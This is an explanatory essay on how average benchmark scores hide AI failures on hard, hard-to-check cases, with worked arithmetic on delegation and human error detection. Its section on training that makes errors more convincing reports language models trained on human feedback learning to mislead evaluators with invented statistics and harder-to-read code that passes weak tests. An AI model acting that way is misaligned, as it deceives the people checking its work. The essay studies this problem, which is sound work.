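# When average AI test scores hide failures on the cases people most need to hand over

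## What does an average test score tell you, and what does it leave out?

Researchers and developers usually measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the system's output on each. Each test case, called an item, consists of an input and a standard for judging the output. Under the simplest rule, a right output scores 1 and a wrong output scores 0. Average accuracy is then the share of items the system gets right, with every item counting equally. Companies quote this number when they announce a new model, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

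A system with a high average score can still fail often on one kind of case. This matters most when people find that kind of case hard themselves, because hard cases are often the ones they most want to hand over, and a person who could not have produced the right answer may also struggle to notice a wrong one. The problem arises in systems ranging from software that reads chest X-rays to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

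SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 items, each a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and it writes a change to the code. Automatic tests then check whether the change works. Reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each repair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, they put 196 repairs at under 15 minutes, 45 at over an hour, and the rest in between. A subset of items that share a feature, such as an estimated repair time of over an hour, is called a stratum (plural strata).

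Those 45 long repairs are 9% of the items, so they determine 9% of the score. Nobody chose that share to reflect how much long repairs matter. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, trace the shortage of long repairs to how the makers collected the items. The makers kept only repairs that the projects had accepted and that included changes to the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Human reviewers then removed reports without a clear scope. Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the remaining items.

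Every benchmark has weights of this kind. Its average accuracy is the sum, over all strata, of the accuracy on each stratum times that stratum's share of the items. Each share is therefore a weight, whether or not the test's designers thought about it.

The average score estimates how often the system will be right on cases drawn at random from the same pool as the test. It also lets you compare systems quickly, and because it uses every test item, it is less affected by luck than a score on a few dozen of them.

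Whether an average score is enough depends partly on what people do with the output. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to an AI system as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do the job by hand, give it to the AI and check the output, or give it to the AI without checking. Checking takes effort in their model, and each further bit of checking takes more than the last, so it can be rational to stop early. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) point out in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that users who delegate may also lack the expertise or time to review what the system did. Here, delegation means handing over a task and checking the result only in part or not at all.

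Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. Of these, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This doesn't measure how carefully they checked the outputs, since someone can read an output closely and find nothing to change.

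### Two imaginary models

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 900 of them routine and 100 hard, and two models take it.

| | Routine (900 items) | Hard (100 items) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% (882 right) | 60% (60 right) | 94.2% |
| Model B | 94% (846 right) | 80% (80 right) | 92.6% |

Model A scores 1.6 points higher than Model B and would rank above it on a leaderboard. It makes 58 mistakes in all, against Model B's 74, but 40 of Model A's mistakes are on hard cases, where Model B makes only 20. A user can't choose between them from the table alone, because the choice also depends on how many hard cases the user has, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone would catch it.

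A model with a higher average score can do worse on longer tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archive of results from a company that tests models, lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 79.6% when both run with the same simple tools. But on the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, Claude Sonnet 5 solves 32 (76%) and GPT 5.5 solves 21 (50%). Gemini 3.6 Flash has the same average as Claude Sonnet 5, yet it also solves only half of these longer tasks. The gap of eleven tasks is large for a group of 42, but eleven is still a small number of tasks.

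The best models now score well above these levels. Claude Opus 5 leads the archive with 97.0%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because the top scores have so little room to improve. Yet Claude Opus 5 solves 90% of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is just behind it on average, solves all of them. That difference is four tasks, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

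### An early statement of the complaint

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, April 2023) that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely publish the detailed results that would let others find out.

Their leading example is Face++, a commercial system for classifying faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested it and two other commercial products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++ classified 90.0% of the faces correctly, but it misclassified 34.5% of the women with darker skin and 0.8% of the men with lighter skin. A buyer who saw only the 90.0% would have had no reason to suspect either error rate.

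Burnell and colleagues also point out that if someone retested the system on light-skinned faces alone, its accuracy would rise sharply even though its ability to classify faces had not changed. In the original data, Face++ was right on 95.3% of the lighter faces. Such a test is plausible, since Buolamwini and Gebru found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the subjects in one older face benchmark and 86.2% in another, compared with 53.6% in their own.

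Another example in *Science* is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its overall score gives a task about understanding sports as much weight as a task about causal reasoning. Equal weighting may suit some purposes, but Burnell and colleagues object that people who combine scores this way seldom explain or even consider the choice. They want results broken down by the features of the problem that might affect performance, either alongside the average or in place of it. They concede that someone has to label every item for this, and that small subsets of the data can show differences that are only noise.

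Researchers still criticize the reliance on aggregate scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that agents that behave quite differently can get the same score of 0.75. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that focusing on aggregate scores hides faults in the tests themselves.

### Three ways an average misleads

The examples so far mix three separate problems. Results on a small group of cases can barely change the overall score, the test can contain a different mix of cases from the user's own work, and some mistakes can be more serious than others.

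An average can hide failures on hard cases when those cases make up a small share of the test. If Model A got every hard case wrong, its average would fall only from 94.2% to 88.2%, which still looks like the score of a decent system. *BoardSafety* (2026), a benchmark on the safe use of electronic development boards, provides a real example. In 41 of its cases, essential information is missing and the model should say so. Gemma-3-12B scored 69% overall but got only 8 of these 41 right (19.5%), and no other model among the six did better on them. Because the 41 cases make up 13.8% of the benchmark, missing all of them would have lowered Gemma-3-12B's overall score by less than three points. Someone who saw only the overall score could hardly tell a model that sometimes notices missing information from one that never does.

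An average score can also mislead when the test's mix of cases differs from the mix in use, even if every stratum is large. Model A's lead depends on the test's 9-to-1 ratio of routine to hard items. For a user whose work is half routine and half hard, Model A would be right 79% of the time and Model B 87%. The two models are equally accurate when one case in six is hard, and Model B is more accurate when the share is higher.

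Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, found this effect in hospital records. American hospitals report heart procedures to a national registry by answering standard questions about each patient. The researchers had language models answer 232 of these questions from the records of 25 patients, and compared the results with answers that two trained specialists had agreed on. Accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally, but 84.0% when every question did. The easy questions apply to nearly every patient, so they carry more weight in the first average, while many of the harder ones apply to few. The 157 questions with at least 20 answers averaged 91.5%, which implies an average of about 68% for the 75 rarer ones.

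Both figures are correct. The 89.6% is the right figure for a hospital that wants to know what share of its registry entries will be right, because its own work has the same repetition, but not for someone who plans to study one of the rarer questions. The researchers also sorted the questions beforehand by how much clinical reasoning they demand. Accuracy fell from 96.1% in the simplest category to 62.0% in the most demanding, though only four questions in the most demanding category had enough answers to count.

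The mismatch looks much larger across AI agents as a whole. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks concentrate overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work, although most work in both fields is done on computers. Wang and colleagues say this is because test makers prefer tasks that are easy to state and whose results are easy to verify.

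Employment figures are an imperfect guide to how people use AI, because people use it more for some kinds of work than others. In Epoch AI's survey, 57% of workers who design software or computer systems used AI for that work, compared with 25% of those who maintain records. A benchmark that leans towards programming is therefore closer to actual use than job statistics suggest. Even so, actual use would have to be very heavily skewed to match a benchmark in which only three examples in a thousand involve legal work.

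The remaining problem is that average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so Model A, with 58 mistakes, scores higher than Model B, with 74. If a mistake on a hard case does three times as much damage as one on a routine case, Model A's total is 18 plus three times 40, or 138, and Model B's is 54 plus three times 20, or 114, which makes Model B the better choice.

*aiXamine* (2026), which compares language models on safety, security and privacy, raises a related objection to its own overall ranking. A single ranking assumes that every dimension matters equally, but a hospital and a company that wants a coding assistant face different risks. To test how much the weighting mattered, the researchers ranked the models again under six user profiles and 10,000 random sets of weights. The broad tiers held up, but the order within each tier changed. This gives some support for using an average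 to separate strong models from weak ones, but not for using it to choose between close competitors like Model A and Model B.

The same mistake can also harm different people by different amounts. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker who delegates a task and the institution that employs the worker each have their own loss when it goes wrong. If every mistake led to the same awkward conversation for a clerk, the clerk would compare 58 mistakes with 74 and pick Model A. If mistakes on hard cases were three times as bad for the employer as other mistakes, the employer would pick Model B.

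## Which cases matter most when people hand work to an AI?

A user choosing between Model A and Model B needs to do simple arithmetic about their own cases. The most worrying cases are those where the AI often fails and people seldom notice.

Four properties of a case matter here. Frequency is how often similar cases come up in the user's own work. Stakes are the loss that follows if someone uses a wrong output. Unaided accuracy, h, is how often the people concerned would get the case right without the AI, so a low h means they need a lot of help. Detection rate, d, is the probability that a person who checks a wrong output notices the error.

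Cases that are hard to do (low h) are often also hard to check (low d), but a case can be hard in only one of these ways.

| | Easy to check (high d) | Hard to check (low d) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do (high h) | Adding up a restaurant bill | Searching 300 emails for any mention of a nut allergy |
| Hard to do (low h) | Solving a long anagram | Judging whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is cancer |

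Few people see at once that "carthorse" rearranges into "orchestra", but anyone can check it letter by letter. Similarly, a mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program may take years to find, but the program can check it quickly. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether any of 300 emails mentions an allergy, and one does. Anyone who reads them all will find it. But if the AI wrongly reports that nobody mentioned one, nothing in its answer looks odd, and the only real check is to read the emails, which is the work the person wanted to avoid.

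Difficulty labels on benchmarks usually describe how hard a task is to do. The estimated repair times in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, are little help in judging how easily an engineer would spot a bad fix.

### How errors get past the person checking

An undetected error is a wrong output that passes the person's check and goes into use. If the AI gets a case right with probability a, and the person catches an error on that case with probability d, the chance of an undetected error is (1 − a)(1 − d). The rate for a workload is the mean of this product over all its cases. Multiplying each case's product by the loss the error would cause, before taking the mean, accounts for stakes.

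The AI's average accuracy and the average detection rate are not enough to work this out. The mean of a product equals the product of the two means plus their covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together:

undetected error rate = (mean error rate × mean miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the AI makes errors equally often where checking is weak and where it is strong. If its errors cluster where checking is weak, the covariance is positive, and the two averages make the work look safer than it is.

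Suppose that people catch 90% of errors on routine cases and 20% on hard ones. These rates are as imaginary as the two models and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic. Per 1,000 cases, they give:

| | All errors | Undetected, routine | Undetected, hard | Undetected, total | Product of the means alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 1.8 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 9.9 |
| Model B | 74 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 21.4 | 12.6 |

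Model A makes fewer errors than Model B, but more of its errors go undetected. Multiplying the averages underestimates the undetected errors by 23.9 for Model A and 8.8 for Model B, and would lead someone to pick the wrong model. The covariance accounts for these shortfalls.

Model B can still leave fewer undetected errors when people catch more than 20% of the hard ones. If they catch 90% of routine errors, Model B does better as long as they catch less than 82% of the hard ones. Above 82%, Model A does better.

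Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. Some had hoped that two programs written by separate teams would rarely fail on the same input. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on that result. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a matching result for two methods of finding faults in one program. The chance that both methods miss a randomly chosen fault is higher than the product of their average miss rates exactly when their miss rates on individual faults have a positive covariance.

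This holds even if neither method influences the other. If one method misses a fault, the fault is probably hard to detect, so the other method is more likely to miss it too.

A second checker adds less than the average detection rate implies, for the same reason. Suppose a second person, with the same detection rates as the first, independently checks Model A's outputs. The undetected errors fall from 33.8 to 25.8, because both people miss 80% of the errors on hard cases. They would fall to about 6 if the second person missed only 17% of them, which is each checker's miss rate averaged over all cases. A second checker who tended to miss different errors would help more. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance can be negative if one method is strong where the other is weak.

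Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this to a person working with a fallible machine. Their example is a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist, who then decides whether to call the patient back. They looked only at patients who have cancer and used made-up numbers of a realistic size, with 90% of these patients being easy cases and 10% difficult.

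The tool fails on 7% of the easy cases and 41% of the difficult ones. Failure on an easy case makes little difference, raising the share of cancers the specialist misses from 14% to 18%. On a difficult case, it raises that share from 40% to 90%. Overall, the specialist misses 18.9% of the cancers.

Strigini and colleagues then compared two possible upgrades. Making the tool fail a tenth as often on easy cases reduces the share of cancers missed only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases reduces it to 17.1%. But someone who tested the tool by itself would prefer the upgrade for easy cases, because it raises the tool's average accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 93.3% for the other upgrade. Even a perfect tool would leave 16.6% of cancers missed, because the specialist sometimes makes the wrong decision after the tool has marked the right area.

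### What people gain by handing work over

Undetected errors are only half of the comparison, because people working alone make mistakes too. Suppose that a person who catches an AI error redoes the case by hand and succeeds with probability h. The chance of ending up with a right answer is then

a + (1 − a)dh

which is also the formula that Huang and colleagues use for delegated work in their model. Subtracting h gives the gain over working unaided.

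Let h be 97% on routine cases and 30% on hard ones. A person working alone then gets 903 of the 1,000 cases right, and the two models add the following:

| | Right after checking | Gain, routine | Gain, hard | Gain, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 960 | 25 | 32 | 57 |
| Model B | 974 | 20 | 51 | 71 |

Hard cases are a tenth of the workload, but they account for more than half of the gain from Model A and nearly three quarters of the gain from Model B. They also account for 95% of Model A's undetected errors and 75% of Model B's. A user therefore learns little about either model's main benefit or main danger from a test with few hard cases.

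Handing work over can also lower the share of right answers, which happens when a is below h(1 − d)/(1 − dh). If nobody checks the AI's work, this happens whenever the AI is less accurate than the person. With the rates above, the AI must get at least 76% of routine cases right to avoid lowering the share, but only 26% of hard ones, so an AI that gets most hard cases wrong can still raise the share of right answers on them.

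That is not always an improvement, though. The formula gives a failure the same weight whether a person works alone or relies on an AI. People who fail at a hard case alone often know they are stuck and can ask for help or put the decision off, while people who accept a wrong answer from an AI carry on as if it were right.

It also leaves out false alarms, where someone rejects a correct AI answer. Suppose people reject 10% of correct answers and redo those cases by hand. The total gain falls to about 50 cases for Model A and 63 for Model B. On hard cases, checking Model B does more harm than good. Out of 100 such cases, the person catches four errors and fixes about one of them, but also rejects eight correct answers and gets only two or three of those cases right when redoing them. Passing a doubtful case to someone more skilled would then be better than redoing it.

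Another assumption is that a person's success on a second attempt is unrelated to the AI's mistake. Even among routine cases, the ones the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, and seeing the AI's wrong answer may lead a person to make the same error. This matters more for Model B, which makes three times as many routine errors, leaving more for people to fix. If people could fix only half of the routine errors they caught, the gain would be about 49 cases with either model, eliminating Model B's advantage.

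The calculation also uses the same detection rates for both models, although one model's mistakes could be more plausible than the other's. Even if people caught none of Model B's errors on hard cases, it would leave 25.4 undetected errors per 1,000, still fewer than Model A. But if people caught only 67% of Model B's routine errors, instead of 90%, the two models would leave the same number of undetected errors. A buyer would therefore want detection rates measured on each model's own outputs.

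### When checking takes effort

So far d has been a fixed number, but people choose how carefully to check. Huang and colleagues find that a rational worker's best choice can be bad for the employer.

In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Handing over a task without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by 1.4 units for the worker and 2.6 for the employer. The worker therefore gains by handing over any task that would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer counts the worker's effort at only 30% of its value, so it loses even on tasks that take 5 units of effort, the most in the example. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker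 isn't lazy or mistaken about the AI.

The worker's behaviour can also change suddenly. In the basic model, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work handed over, so the best share is either none or all of it. Of two workers with almost the same checking ability, one may therefore hand over everything and the other nothing. A small improvement in checking ability can lower the quality of the work if it leads someone to start delegating before their checks are good enough to make up for the AI's extra errors. A better AI can have the same effect on people who check badly.

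Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which harder tasks lower both the worker's and the AI's chances of success and make checking more burdensome. AI still improved some people's work and worsened others'. In this version, though, a given amount of checking effort catches the same share of errors on every task. If some errors are hard to see however long a person looks, results on hard tasks are worse than the model implies.

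The records of one clinician reading chest X-rays illustrate how to estimate the detection rate, d, from real data. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. Putting these figures into the formula gives a detection rate of only 9%. But this estimate depends on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician with its help, so it is too weak to support conclusions about clinicians.

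Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible person should keep checking an AI's draft for errors. The answer depends on the average time needed to find an error, the time needed to repair it, and the time lost later if nobody finds it. If these are 5 minutes, 10 minutes and 10 hours, the best amount of checking leaves an undetected error in 0.85% of drafts. As the AI becomes more accurate, the person checks less, so the work gets faster but the rate of undetected errors stays at 0.85%. That rate falls only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

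The 0.85% is the time needed to find an error (5 minutes) divided by the extra time lost by missing it (590 minutes). If an error took an hour to find, the figure would be about 10%. So even someone who checks the right amount will let many more errors through where checking is slow.

In Lijo's model, someone who believes that the AI errs half as often as it really does will let through twice as many errors, as long as they still do some checking. An average score can cause this kind of overtrust. A person who knows only Model A's average expects an error in 5.8% of cases, but the true rate on hard cases is 40%. If they check every case as if the average applied, they will let through almost seven times as many errors on hard cases as someone who knew the true rate. For Model B the factor is 2.7.

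Lijo tested over-trust by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. This supports the prediction for one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, but it isn't evidence about people.

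Estimates of the time AI saves often leave out undetected errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compared AI systems with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In the 220 tasks analysed for speed, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster than the professional.

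For a more realistic estimate, Patwardhan and colleagues supposed that an expert reviews the AI's version and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is then

AI time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

where w is the share of AI versions that graders preferred to the professional's, 39% for GPT-5. The speedup shrinks from 90 times to 1.12 times, or to 1.39 times if the expert can keep asking the AI for new versions.

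This formula has no term for a bad output that the reviewer accepts. In the terms used above, d is 1, and h is also 1 because the expert's own version always counts as good. If reviewers caught only half of the bad outputs, the formula would give a speedup of about 1.7. Worse checking would raise the measured speedup because an error that nobody notices takes no time to fix.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts graded the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

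### When to accept the AI's answer

People can also decide case by case whether to rely on the AI. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. The person gains 1 point for a right decision, loses β points for a wrong one, and loses λ points for the effort of solving a case.

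If the AI's confidence p is a reliable guide to how often it is right, accepting earns p − (1 − p)β on average. Solving the case earns h − (1 − h)β − λ. The person should therefore accept when

p ≥ h − λ/(1 + β)

People should accept less confident answers from an AI on cases they are less likely to get right alone, because they have less reason to turn down even a poor answer. With the values from Bansal and colleagues' main experiments (β = 1 and λ = 0.5) and the imaginary figures for h, a person should accept an answer at 72% confidence or more on a routine case, and at 5% or more on a hard one. Bansal and colleagues don't explore how this threshold varies between cases, because they give the person the same accuracy on every case.

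When an AI's confidence is below the threshold, the person ignores its answer, so it makes no difference whether that answer was right. An AI that is less accurate overall can therefore be more useful if it is right more often on the cases where people rely on it.

They tested the idea by training models to maximize the joint payoff of the AI and a simulated person who followed the rule above. On one artificial dataset, a simple model's payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 points per decision, although its accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. But on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the actual payoff fell. The training had mostly raised the payoff predicted from the models' own confidence. The experiments show that the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner, but they don't provide a dependable way to train a better one.

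### What people choose to delegate

The idea that people most want help with hard cases needs qualifying. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States on how much AI involvement they would want in one of 100 tasks, from none to full automation. No task averaged close to full automation, and most people wanted to lead and have the AI assist.

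Trust in the AI's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. People were generally less willing to delegate difficult tasks, especially ones that call for creativity or social skill. But for expert tasks, they wanted somewhat more AI involvement when they were less confident that a qualified person could do the job.

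The survey predates today's chatbots, and each task had only about five ratings per version of the questionnaire. It also measured what people said about whole tasks, which can differ from what they do with single cases. Someone who hands over a task because most of it is routine also hands over its hard cases. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even where the advice was less accurate.

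A person may also doubt whether the AI has the right goals. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning what the AI believes and wants would lead the person to rank the options as it does. The standard is lower for one particular kind of work, because an AI that knows more can make better decisions on balance even if its goals differ somewhat from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues judge such a case by adding up the losses from wrong decisions, weighting each loss by how often that kind of decision arises. Their framework has no checking step, so every wrong decision takes effect.

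They also point out that delegation can change which decisions arise, since an AI may take on problems that the person would never have attempted. The relevant case frequencies are therefore those in the work people will hand over once they have the AI, which may differ from those in their past work. If Model A's good record on routine cases encouraged people to give it more hard ones, raising these from a tenth of the workload to a fifth, its undetected errors would nearly double, from 33.8 to 65.6 per 1,000.

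## Can people tell when the answer to a hard question is wrong?

The worked example used made-up detection rates of 90% on routine cases and 20% on hard ones. Measured rates vary with the task, the people and the AI, but in experiments people commonly miss a third or more of the wrong outputs they check. They also don't seem to get more suspicious when a question is hard.

### Early evidence from 32 models

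Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and reworked information such as timetables. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

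To compare difficulty across tasks, the researchers asked people how likely a person was to fail at each kind of item. They then looked for a simple feature that tracked their answers, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and converted it to a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24427 and 7120 rates about 35, and a 16-letter anagram rates about 97.

Zhou and colleagues classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model declined to answer or wrote something that wasn't an answer. The larger models with more training in following instructions got more questions right but avoided far fewer. They often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have produced nothing usable. As questions got harder, the models made more errors but hardly avoided any more questions.

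In a second study, people recruited online marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They could recognise hard questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. The researchers looked for a safe region, meaning a range of difficulty where the models seldom erred and people seldom accepted the errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to check. The questions about cities, science and timetables had no such region.

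Most of the participants weren't experts and couldn't have checked a graduate-level chemistry answer, however careful they were. They also had no use for the answers, unlike someone who has handed over real work. None of the 32 models reasoned at length before answering or used outside tools, so their error rates are now out of date. The finding on how well people spot mistakes may have held up better, but that depends on whether newer models' mistakes are easier or harder to see.

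### Training that makes errors more convincing

Training language models on human feedback may make their errors harder for people to spot. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain errors, this process rewards the language model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by comparing small models before and after the training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers hired for the study had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether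 it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
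| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but detection rates for wrong answers fell by 18 to 24 percentage points. After the first kind of training, readers misjudged 58.5% of all the answers they saw, which is worse than random guessing.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But the programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test a student wrote. On the reading task, the trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

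The models had only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the time limits were strict, so these rates may not apply to current systems. They still show that how often people catch errors depends on the model as well as the case. If the share of errors people caught were 18 percentage points lower for Model B than for Model A, on both routine and hard cases, Model B would leave about 35 undetected errors per 1,000 cases, slightly more than Model A's 33.8. A gap at the low end of the range Wen and colleagues found would therefore reverse the choice between the two models.

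### When the public asks for medical advice

People who consult an AI also decide what to tell it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes how Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Participants read a scenario written by doctors, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next. Some used a language model, while a control group used other sources or their own judgement.

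According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Participants with a search engine did slightly better at identifying the condition, naming it more than 40% of the time. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

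Poor checking alone can't explain this. If the models had been right 95% of the time for these users, people who accepted every answer would have been right 95% of the time too. But participants left out details, and some ignored correct diagnoses. Two of them described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. The one who reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" was correctly told to seek help at once. The other, who reported a "terrible headache", was told that it might be a migraine and that resting in a dark room would help.

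The models often mixed good and bad advice, and participants also struggled to tell them apart. The trial doesn't cleanly measure how often people caught bad advice, and its models date from 2024. Its more important lesson for testing is that the AI's own accuracy, a, can depend on who is using it.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A better AI leaves fewer errors for people to find, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them.

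| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column shows that worse checking doesn't always lead to a worse outcome. If people checked AI outputs in this way, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce undetected errors about fivefold instead of tenfold. The gain would disappear only if people missed ten times the share of errors, or if they responded to the better AI by giving it much more or much harder work.

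Experienced people show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that specialists reading breast X-rays missed cancers when only 1% of the cases had cancer, but found those same cancers when half did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment with no such effect, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

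The obvious ways to help people find rare targets have done little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short periods of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but these periods also led to more false alarms.

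All of this evidence comes from visual search. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) extends the argument to people reviewing text from AI systems. This extension is plausible but needs its own experiments.

### Do experts do better?

Recent studies of specialists have had mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times.

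The detailed counts are less reassuring. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician had started with a wrong answer, and none ended up with the right one. Some of these physicians may have doubted CORA's answer without knowing a better one, but the result fits the idea that people are least able to correct an AI on cases they can't solve themselves. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

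Citations made CORA's errors more persuasive. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source did. The groups were small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already believed CORA may have judged its sources more favorably.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

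Even experts may not make good use of correct answers. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show how much expertise adds. Practice at a particular task does seem to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the pool of raters had more experience.

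### Does more time help?

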